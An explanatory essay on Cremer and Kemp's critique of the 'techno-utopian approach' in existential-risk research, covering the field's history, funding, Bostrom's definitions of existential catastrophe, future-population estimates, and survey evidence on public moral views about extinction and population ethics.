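# The "techno-utopian approach" critique and the case for democratising existential-risk research

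## What is existential-risk research, and what did the 2021 paper argue?

Existential-risk studies is a small academic and think-tank field that studies how humanity could die out or suffer a global disaster. Its researchers identify the dangers, trace their causes, debate what would make such an outcome bad, and propose ways to prevent it. The field formed in the early 2000s and grew mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors provided much of its money. In December 2021, two of its own researchers, Cremer and Kemp, published a long critique called *Democratising Risk*. *Democratising Risk* argued that a single outlook, which they named the techno-utopian approach, had shaped the field's definitions, methods and policy advice. They thought that few people outside the field share this outlook, and that citizens should have a say over what the field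 recommends.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. One example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide loss of life, whether or not the survivors could recover. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of about 10% of humanity. The Black Death meets most definitions of a global catastrophe, though humanity recovered from it.

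How researchers classify a danger greatly affects how much attention they think it deserves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers founded the field, wrote in 2002 that past wars and epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them had settled the long-term fate of the species. On that view, a disaster that humanity recovers from deserves far less attention than one it doesn't.

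Almost everyone can agree on what extinction is, but people dispute what counts as destroying humanity's "potential", because that depends on what one hopes humanity will become. The field usually treats every existential risk as a global catastrophic risk too. This is obviously right for extinction, but less obviously right for a permanent halt in technological progress, which Bostrom counts as existential and which need not kill anybody.

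### How the field formed

Writers and scientists worried about human extinction long before it became a research field. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the idea from Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) to the Manhattan Project scientists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and then to the nuclear-winter studies of the 1980s, which suggested that soot from firestorms could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. Most of this work dealt with a single danger.

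Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, which grouped dangers by their outcome, whatever their cause. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This included extinction, but also a collapse without recovery or a civilisation that stops developing too soon. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he estimated that the future at stake could hold some 10²³ biological people per century in our supercluster of galaxies, or 10³⁸ simulated minds if our descendants turned planets into computers. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refined the definition and tied it to technological maturity, which he defined as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this account, never reaching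 that level, or reaching it and then ruining it, is an existential catastrophe.

Beard and Torres call the work that grew from these papers the first wave of existential-risk studies. Its values came from total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, and from transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to use technology to move beyond present human biology. Its method was older. Researchers listed possible causes of disaster (asteroids, engineered pandemics, hostile machines), traced the causal chain from each one to catastrophe, and looked for a place to break it. This works well enough if the chains are few and simple.

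The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape after 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who want to give a significant part of their income to the charities that do most for well-being. The movement began with global poverty, and it ranks causes by how neglected, tractable and important they are. Some members then reasoned that if most people who will ever live will live in the future, most of the good lies there too. Longtermism grew from this reasoning, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead set it out at length in his doctoral thesis. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition of existential catastrophe that no longer mentioned technological maturity. Under their definition, a catastrophe is existential if it wipes out much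 of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

A third wave formed as researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy joined the field. They focus less on which single event could kill everyone and more on why societies are fragile. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, for instance, distinguish the hazard (a supervolcano erupts), the vulnerability (world agriculture fails) and the exposure that links them (less sunlight reaches the ground everywhere). On this view, a modest shock can do existential damage if it hits a weak enough system. Many in this wave also reject the duty to maximise future value and give more attention to slow problems such as soil loss.

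Beard and Torres acknowledge that the division into waves is a convenience, since individual scholars moved between waves and the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. Torres also contributed to the third wave, so the history is partly a participant's account, and it stops in 2020. The first version of this history, *Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020), described the field's founding worldview as "techno-utopian" a year before Cremer and Kemp used the word to name the approach they criticised. Cremer and Kemp cited the newer frameworks, but objected that few others did and that none of the frameworks offered a different definition of existential risk.

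### Institutions and money

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018. Beard and Torres think money was perhaps effective altruism's largest contribution to the field.

Much of it came through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Cremer and Kemp checked its grants database on 1 December 2021 and counted over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for potential risks from AI. They cautioned that not all of the AI money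 concerned existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute had received more than $14 million. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre.

Several of these bodies look different in 2026. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. It said in its closing statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In the institute's final report, its researcher Anders Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation", according to the philosophy blog Daily Nous in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. The university used milder language, quoted in the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, and wrote of a "difficult decision" about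 an institute that had made an important contribution. The freeze began before Cremer and Kemp published their critique, so the critique cannot have started the trouble.

The Cambridge centre is still open, and since November 2023 it has been one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Open Philanthropy also still operates, now as Coefficient Giving. It announced the change on 18 November 2025 and said its mission was the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a press release that day, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and attributed the new name to its growing work for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

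### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

When the paper came out, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own employers. But they accept the field's purpose and call the study of human extinction "commendable and overdue". The paper's argument has five steps, starting with who holds the field's values and ending with who should control its advice.

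The paper first objects that the techno-utopian approach is unrepresentative. The approach combines total utilitarianism and transhumanism with strong longtermism, the view that in many important choices the best option is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. Cremer and Kemp think few people worldwide hold this combination of views. They grant that rarity has no bearing on whether the views are true, but argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is correct, a project on behalf of the whole species should not rely entirely on one that few people hold. Although the field's scholars do not make policy themselves, Cremer and Kemp argue that they are seeking influence and getting it: a report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk, Boris Johnson referred to Ord while he was prime minister, and a think tank was bringing the field's advice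 to the British government.

Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers' definitions of existential risk take sides on what makes a future good. Under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. Ord avoids this in *The Precipice* (2020) by referring to humanity's "longterm potential" without specifying what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp find this wording worse in one respect, because Bostrom states his values and readers can reject them, whereas an abstract definition can carry the same values unnoticed. They want researchers to separate two empirical questions (what causes global catastrophes, and what could cause extinction) from two ethical ones (how bad extinction would be, and which forms of society are good).

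Cremer and Kemp also criticise the approach's method, which they say treats risk as a list of hazards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also considers vulnerability, exposure and response risk, the chance that an action meant to reduce a danger causes harm. Ord, for example, looks at supervolcanoes, but Cremer and Kemp argue that a much smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it set off failures in critical infrastructure. They also distrust expected-value calculations in which the probabilities are little better than guesses. These criticisms of method don't depend on the paper's other arguments. A hazard list would be a poor risk assessment even if everyone were a transhumanist, and the field could improve it by hiring disaster researchers, without putting anything to a vote.

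The fourth and most serious claim is that the field's remedies could cause disaster. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that humanity might survive some future technologies only under constant worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. Cremer and Kemp fear that aspiring autocrats would find this argument very useful, whatever Bostrom intended. They cite the Cold War, when the nuclear threat was used to justify giving the US President sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They also ask why researchers in the field so seldom recommend banning a dangerous technology. These researchers prefer differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Under Bostrom's definition, a lasting halt to technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, which gives those who follow the techno-utopian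 approach a reason to avoid bans.

Cremer and Kemp write that the techno-utopian approach is prone to "an especially high level of response risk", but they say in the same passage that they will not compare it with alternatives. Their examples make a case that the danger exists, but not that it is greater than under other ways of studying catastrophe.

They propose democratic control as the remedy. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define democracy as a large, cognitively diverse group deliberating and voting with equal decision-making power. First, they argue that human survival is a communal project, so anyone who would exclude a view needs a compelling argument. Second, they claim that diverse groups reason better, citing formal work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Third, they argue that voters would restrain risk-taking, since people are unlikely to approve a gamble that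 might kill them. They want a more diverse field, whose policy recommendations would go through citizens' assemblies and then need approval from the wider public. They also ask researchers to keep the science apart from the ethics, state moral and empirical assumptions openly, and borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research.

### Publication and versions

Cremer and Kemp posted the paper on SSRN, a repository for working papers, on 28 December 2021, and later reported that they had been pressured not to publish it. It went up on the preprint server arXiv in January 2022 with the same abstract. On 3 September 2024 it appeared as the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, which opens with Beard and Torres's history. The publisher's page for Cremer and Kemp (2024) gives new affiliations for both, listing Cremer as a doctoral student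 in an Oxford psychology laboratory and Kemp as a fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Studies.

The book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) is nearly the same as the 2021 paper, with the same sections, examples and closing reforms. Cremer and Kemp reworded their definition of "existential ethics", the study of which forms of society are good, so that it now explicitly covers how societies should be organised in the present as well as humanity's potential in the deep future.

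The only substantive change is in the summary. The 2021 abstract warned that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm". The 2024 chapter replaces the abstract with a list of highlights, which states that existential-risk studies "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'". This wording drops the "perhaps" and extends the charge to the entire field. Nothing new in the body of the chapter supports the stronger wording, and the argument there still concerns the techno-utopian approach in particular. The chapter's funding totals are still those of December 2021, and its citation counts date from May of that year.

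## What is the techno-utopian approach, and how dominant is it?

The critique depends on the techno-utopian approach existing and being as influential as Cremer and Kemp claim. They take its three pillars (transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism) mostly from Bostrom's papers and the work of two Oxford philosophers, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Many people hold one of these views without the others, and most of the conclusions that worry Cremer and Kemp follow only from combining them.

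### The three pillars

The "posthumans" transhumanists envision might be modified humans, cyborgs, androids or minds running as computer simulations. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman would require longer and safer lives and greater intelligence and well-being. In the extreme, this could mean immortality and superintelligence.

Transhumanism bears on existential risk because Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. He sees no reason to think that the boundary of our species matches the boundary of what we value. He argues that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, but that permanently losing the possibility of such a change might be.

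Cremer and Kemp title their discussion of total utilitarianism "Humans as containers", a description few total utilitarians would choose. Bostrom himself does not try to settle which moral theory is correct, but works through a simplified version of one class of theories. In this version, a life usually has significant positive value, two similar lives have twice the value of one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He says these assumptions could be relaxed, but his calculations about the future depend on them.

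In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had used the same kind of reasoning to ask what is lost when technology develops late. Each century of delay in settling the nearby universe means lives that never happen. He still concluded that arriving safely matters far more than arriving soon, because the universe will last for billions of years and even a delay of several million years is brief by comparison. On this reasoning, only a permanent delay counts as a disaster.

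Greaves and MacAskill (2021) distinguish two versions of strong longtermism in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The axiological version concerns only which options are best, while the deontic version holds that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in deciding what we should do. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill think both versions hold even if the "far future" begins a hundred years from now.

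In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley start from two empirical premises, that the expected number of future people is vast and that we can act now in ways that predictably affect them, such as by lowering the risk of extinction. They add the moral premise that all the consequences of our actions matter, and that their importance doesn't depend on when they happen. None of these premises requires anyone to value posthuman life.

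### How the pillars fit together

Cremer and Kemp connect the pillars in one argument. A future with the most advanced technology possible could hold enormous value, partly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling. Failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to, would be an existential catastrophe. We therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent this, through exceptional actions if necessary.

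Removing each pillar in turn shows what it contributes. A total utilitarian who rejects transhumanism would have to give up the largest population estimates, which depend on simulated minds, but would still want ordinary humans to spread to other stars. Without total utilitarianism, it is no longer obvious that a future with more people is better, and a small, contented population might be as good as an enormous one. Someone who accepts both but rejects strong longtermism can agree that most value may lie in the future and still refuse to sacrifice much for it today.

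### The size of the future

The argument's strength depends on estimates of how many people could one day exist. These estimates vary enormously because they rest on very different assumptions.

| Estimate | What it counts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Expected future people (Global Priorities Institute) | A 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century |
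| 10¹⁶ | Possible future lives on Earth (Bostrom) | A billion people at a time for a billion years |
| 10³² | Possible biological human lives in the reachable universe (from Bostrom's 10³⁴ years of life) | One planet for every thousand stars can support a billion people for a billion years |
| 10³⁸ per century | Simulated minds in our supercluster of galaxies (Cremer and Kemp, from Bostrom) | Our descendants settle the supercluster quickly and turn planets and other bodies into computers |
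| 10⁵² | Possible simulated lives in the reachable universe (Bostrom) | Computers powered by stars, as explained below |
| 10⁵⁸ | Possible happy simulated lives (Cremer and Kemp, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*) | Wider settlement of the universe |

Estimates for Earth start from a population of a billion lasting a billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is smaller because they multiply by the probability that humanity lasts that long.

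For simulated minds, Bostrom supposes that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, about a quadrillion times the present world population. He multiplies this by the number of reachable stars and an average stellar lifetime of five billion years. The result holds only if a computer running the right program would be conscious and somebody chooses to use the stars this way. The 10³⁸ figure is a rate for one supercluster, so it isn't directly comparable with the totals.

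Cremer and Kemp object that the case for putting the far future first often relies on continued technological development, happy future people and settlement of other stars. This is a fair objection to the larger population estimates, but less so to the figure of 10¹⁴ future people, which doesn't depend on space travel or digital minds. When Greaves and MacAskill allow for these, they think any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10²⁴, according to *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

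Some philosophers deal with moral uncertainty by weighting each moral theory by how likely they think it is, then adding up the results. Cremer and Kemp point out that total utilitarianism tends to win these sums if one assumes a huge future population, so someone who thinks the theory is probably false may still end up acting on it.

### Four ways to fail

Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes, according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or "plateaus" at a level far below the maximum. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, as in a rich world where intelligent machines that feel nothing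 have replaced us. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, perhaps after meeting hostile extraterrestrials.

Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they write that failure in this scheme is "anything but" the full exploration of possible options and full exploitation of available matter. He requires only that a mature civilisation have the relevant technologies available, whether or not it uses them, and he counts it as a success if humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential before the universe runs down. But he does want humanity on a path that eventually gathers most of the cosmic resources within its reach and uses them almost as well as possible, so they exaggerate his position only in degree.

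Cremer and Kemp's best example, a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress, falls under plateauing. Bostrom imagines a plateau as a world regime that blocks change, perhaps with constant surveillance and psychoactive drugs. The definition puts both societies in the same class because it depends only on what technology a society has.

Bostrom has a partial defence. He says that extinction and stagnation are defined in purely descriptive terms, and that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition. So one could classify the static society this way without condemning it. But he also writes that the other classes are of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, because they too could cause an enormous loss of expected value.

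The population estimates explain how he reaches this conclusion. His figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which is the static society, so by that measure the society is a complete success. Measured against 10⁵² simulated lives, it achieves one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible and is almost as bad as extinction next year. One can therefore think extinction terrible because 10¹⁶ people would never live, and still deny that the static society is a catastrophe. It looks like one only under the estimates that include space settlement or digital minds.

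Bostrom would add that such a society is unlikely to last. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out. He thinks that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely it is to end in progress or collapse. In about a billion years, the Sun may also make Earth uninhabitable. These are good reasons to doubt that stopping is safe, but they don't apply to the example, which stipulates that the society lasts a billion years.

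*Existential Risks*, Bostrom's 2002 paper, contains a more forgiving idea than his later work. It describes a "terminal" risk as one that kills its targets or cripples them so badly that they lose most of their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". By that description, a society content without new technology would not have suffered a terminal harm. But the paper's formal definition refers to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and leaves out what anyone aspires to.

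### Does the approach exist, and does it dominate?

Cremer and Kemp report that some reviewers of their drafts told them that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or that if it did, it certainly wasn't dominant. They respond that the approach is an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model that a scholar compares with real cases. They say that texts and thinkers vary in their specifics but share a broad vision, and that we can likewise talk about capitalism even though capitalist countries differ.

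This is a reasonable way to describe an intellectual movement. It lets Cremer and Kemp discuss what Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill have in common without having to find an author who accepts every part. But it also makes the claim hard to refute, because they can treat any counterexample as another variation. If Ord gives non-utilitarian reasons for his conclusions, for example, they can call him a milder case. Economists can name countries that aren't capitalist, but Cremer and Kemp refer only to publications that share "a significant number" of the approach's elements, and never say how many is enough.

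They suggest a better test in a footnote, where they write that their criticisms apply to whichever elements a publication relies on. A critic can then ask whether a particular author holds a particular view and whether an objection depends on it, so it matters much less whether a single "approach" exists. The objection about static societies, for example, applies fully to Bostrom's definition but much less clearly to Ord's.

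The evidence that the techno-utopian approach is dominant is thin. On 10 May 2021, Cremer and Kemp found 1,046 Google Scholar citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, against 24 for the alternative framework by Liu, Lauta and Maas. They mention another alternative, by Shahar Avin and colleagues, but give no count for it. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers were then about nineteen and eight years old, while the other was less than three, so the gap of more than forty to one shrinks to about four to one if we count citations per paper per year. New papers also take time to gather citations, and people cite papers they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp do here.

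As further evidence, they write that the approach characterises almost every well-known text on existential risk, and name *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which came out in 2022, after they had first posted the paper. Elsewhere they list six popular books on the subject, but only three are among these examples. The others are by Martin Rees, Stuart Russell and Brian Christian. Among funders, they cite Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose "Most Important Century" essays they say strongly echo the approach. Karnofsky's views mattered because he helped to direct a great deal of money, but his essays can't show what the people he funded believed.

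The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that most people who use the term "existential risk" rely on Bostrom's definition or a close descendant. The alternative frameworks did not offer a competing definition. But people can use the definition without sharing the values behind it. Someone who works on vaccine stockpiles or volcanic eruptions, for example, may borrow the term and never think about posthumans.

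It is even harder to say what the field believes now. The highlights of the 2024 chapter state that the approach "currently" dominates, but the body of the chapter calls it "historically dominant", and the summary on the publisher's page for Cremer and Kemp uses nearly the same words. The citation counts are too old to show that the approach dominates now. A survey that asked the field's researchers about each pillar separately would settle most of this argument, but Cremer and Kemp don't provide one. Bostrom's institute, the approach's original home, closed in 2024, but that is little evidence of what researchers elsewhere believe.

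Some readers also object to the name, saying that "utopian" is derogatory and misrepresents researchers who are often pessimistic about technology. The second objection has some merit. Bostrom is hopeful about the future that technology could bring, but he thinks that most of the biggest existential risks come from future technologies, and he reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. The first objection is weaker, since Bostrom himself published an essay called *Letter from Utopia* in 2008.

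### Does the field need these values?

Perhaps the most important reply is that people can want to prevent human extinction without being total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord appeals to civilisational virtues and to obligations between generations. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. That project includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society and our interest in our grandchildren's lives. Bostrom also suggests that we have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that extinction would frustrate a great many people's preferences.

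Cremer and Kemp answer that these are reasons to care about extinction but don't show that the far future should take priority over the present. This is true of most of them. Adams's project could continue for a very long time in a society with no new technology, though its scientists might run out of things to do. Bostrom concedes that moral theories may differ substantially on how bad an existential catastrophe is and how much priority to give preventing it.

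Even someone with no settled moral theory could accept one of his arguments. He says we may not yet know what is most valuable, so we should preserve our ability to find out and act on it, which requires more knowledge, better cooperation and more powerful technology. On this view, permanent stagnation would be a loss. But the argument counts only against an irreversible halt, because a society that chose to stop and could start again would have kept its options.

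Greaves and MacAskill more directly challenge Cremer and Kemp's claim that the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism is weak. In their abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, they claim that their case is "quite robust" to different views about population ethics, how to add up benefits to different people, and decision theory. Southan (2022) explains one reason in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*. Even if you see no value in adding happy people to the world, you can still do an enormous amount of good by making people's lives slightly better if a very large population is going to exist anyway. Cremer and Kemp don't discuss this argument when they call the non-utilitarian case weak.

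A popular defence of the view, the forum post *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, makes the same appeal to numbers. It describes a world in which nearly everyone lives in giant underground civilisations, and our policies affect trillions of them for every person on the surface. We would surely think their interests came first. The comparison is persuasive if you accept that we can affect future people as reliably as a policy affects people who already exist, the premise critics of longtermism are most likely to doubt.

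Philosophers who work on longtermism also disagree about whether any of this creates a duty. The deontic version of longtermism, which claims that it does, depends on what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*: when enough value is at stake, ordinary moral limits and personal freedoms become insignificant, and we ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds to reject this principle. He also raises the non-identity problem. Most actions that change the distant future also change who will be born, so we usually haven't made the people who live then worse off, and it is unclear that we owe it to them to act differently. The Global Priorities Institute published both his paper and Greaves and MacAskill's.

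## Are these values out of step with what most people think?

Philosophers who specialise in longtermism disagree about how demanding it is, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people outside the field share its outlook. They had little direct evidence for this, and experiments on ordinary people's moral judgements have found that the public accepts some of the field's premises and rejects others.

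### Why popularity might matter

As Cremer and Kemp concede, a view isn't false just because few people hold it. Their argument rests on moral uncertainty, since every moral theory has implications that most of us find hard to accept. Total utilitarians, for example, must accept that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of perfectly happy people, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. People who want to maximise average well-being avoid this, but must accept that adding an unhappy person to a miserable world improves it if they are slightly less unhappy than the rest.

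Everyone shares the risk of relying on a mistaken theory about human survival. Cremer and Kemp conclude that researchers should study public views on extinction and the far future and use the findings to constrain their theories. Experts may still reject a common intuition, but they need strong arguments to do so.

This argument has a gap. If popularity is no guide to truth, moral uncertainty gives us a reason to consult several plausible theories, but no reason to favour the ones with the most supporters. A field made up equally of utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would take account of moral uncertainty and could still be very unlike the world's population, most of which is religious. Cremer and Kemp need a further premise, either that many people's judgements are some evidence of what is right, or that people should have a say over risks they bear. Either premise would make public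 opinion relevant, and Cremer and Kemp rely on both when they argue for democratic control.

### Philosophers and transhumanists

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and only some utilitarians are total utilitarians, so the share of total utilitarians must be smaller. The 23.6% figure matches the PhilPapers survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009. When they repeated it in 2020, about 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, about 32% towards deontology (which judges actions by duties and rules) and about 37% towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Respondents could endorse more than one theory in 2020, so the apparent rise in consequentialism may not be real. Total utilitarians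 are a minority among philosophers, but no rival theory has a majority either.

The evidence about transhumanism is weaker. In 2007, 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association answered a survey. About 90% were men, and the median age was 30 to 33. The survey shows who joined the association, but not how many other people would agree with its members. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that they don't know how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked.

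Their best argument is that, logically, a combination of three views can't be more common than the least common of them, so the full techno-utopian package is almost certainly rare. But the same is true of nearly any detailed outlook, including one that combines moral pluralism, deliberative democracy and caution about technology.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Parfit devised a way to find out whether someone shares the field's view that extinction is far worse than any disaster humanity recovers from. He compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone, and asked whether the difference between the first two or the last two is greater. He expected most people to choose the first difference, which accounts for most of the deaths. He thought the second was much greater.

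In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public how bad they think human extinction would be. In a first survey, 78% of 183 Americans said it would be bad. The researchers then asked new participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the difference in badness was greater between the last two outcomes than between the first two.

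Some participants received only this basic question. Others read about zebras instead of humans, or about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. Another group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it died out. The last group read that, unless everyone died, humanity would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. The table covers only participants who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and shows how many of them found extinction uniquely bad.

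| What participants read | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose main cause is reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Humanity's future will be wonderful | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

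Without a prompt, fewer than one in four members of the public found extinction uniquely bad, compared with six in seven people committed to reducing existential risk. This is the clearest evidence that the field's judgements are unusual, although only 28 people in the second group answered this version of the question.

But the gap is much smaller when people think about the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes after. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which could mean that careful thought leads people towards the field's view. The researchers call this finding suggestive and ask for more research. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the work, they add that laypeople's views on the subject "may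 be relatively unstable".

We shouldn't read the 77% as support for the techno-utopian approach. Participants had to assume that the wonderful future was certain, and its likelihood is one of the things critics dispute. The description also doesn't mention posthumans, space settlement or new machines. It would roughly fit a happy society that stayed on Earth and invented very little, an outcome that Bostrom's definition counts as an existential catastrophe.

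### Are more happy people better?

Total utilitarians think that creating a happy person makes the world better. Many philosophers find it more intuitive that it doesn't, and Jan Narveson held that we favour making existing people happy but are neutral about creating new happy people.

The public seems to agree with the utilitarians. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated how adding one extremely happy person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06. Adding an extremely unhappy person averaged 3.08, so participants thought it about as bad as adding the happy person was good.

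A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about this research, suspected that people were really thinking about benefits to the newcomer's parents and society. That is a reasonable worry about most questions of this kind. But in a further experiment with 369 people, Caviola and colleagues asked some of them to rate adding the happy person to an empty world, where nobody else could benefit, and the average rating was higher, at 5.64. Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the research in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, still has only weak confidence in the finding because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they are choosing between.

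People disagree with total utilitarians about how large a population should be. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to choose between happy civilisations that would last for millions of years and have no problems with resources or overpopulation. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, although ten billion equally happy people have ten times the total well-being. The median ideal population was 1.5 million. Some participants worried about crowding even though the scenario excluded it. The question also didn't specify whether other humans lived elsewhere, so participants who preferred a small civilisation may not have wanted a small total human population.

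People also give suffering more weight than classical utilitarians do, at least when they judge a whole population. When 474 Americans considered a world where some people felt as if they were in love and the rest as if under torture, they wanted about three-quarters to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Torture may simply be more intense than love, but when Caviola and colleagues specified mild feelings of exactly equal intensity, 278 other participants still wanted about 61% to be happy, although more than a third of them were satisfied with 50% or 51%.

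People's answers get more demanding when they imagine creating the world themselves. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people in another study wanted roughly a hundred happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create such a world. The centre, which has a stake in this result, suggests that people might judge the settlement of other planets similarly, but acknowledges that researchers would need to ask them directly.

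### How much do future people count?

Cremer and Kemp write that many people may find it unintuitive to treat possible future lives as morally equivalent to existing ones. In the abstract, though, most people seem happy to do so. Vallinder's *The Long-Term Future* (2019) reports a survey of 403 college-educated Americans, which he ran as research for MacAskill's book on longtermism. On a seven-point scale, respondents agreed on average that people in the distant future matter just as much as people alive today (5.79) and that we should do more to help future generations (6.03). They were close to neutral about accepting a tax rise of five percentage points that would help only future generations (4.25), and mildly hopeful that humanity would spread to other solar systems (4.71).

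These figures are probably too high because participants had just read two passages arguing for longtermism, and few people like to tell a researcher that some people matter less than others.

People disagree more when asked to choose between present and future lives, but their answers are hard to interpret. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports a survey in which older respondents were more likely to favour people alive now, however many future people they could help instead. Some respondents seemed to prefer helping one person 500 years from now to helping a thousand people today, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they meant it. Effective altruists are divided too. Of 377 who answered a question reported in *Time preferences for impact in the EA community*, 44% were roughly indifferent between helping someone today and someone indefinitely far in the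 future, while 25% preferred to help people now and gave less weight to later benefits.

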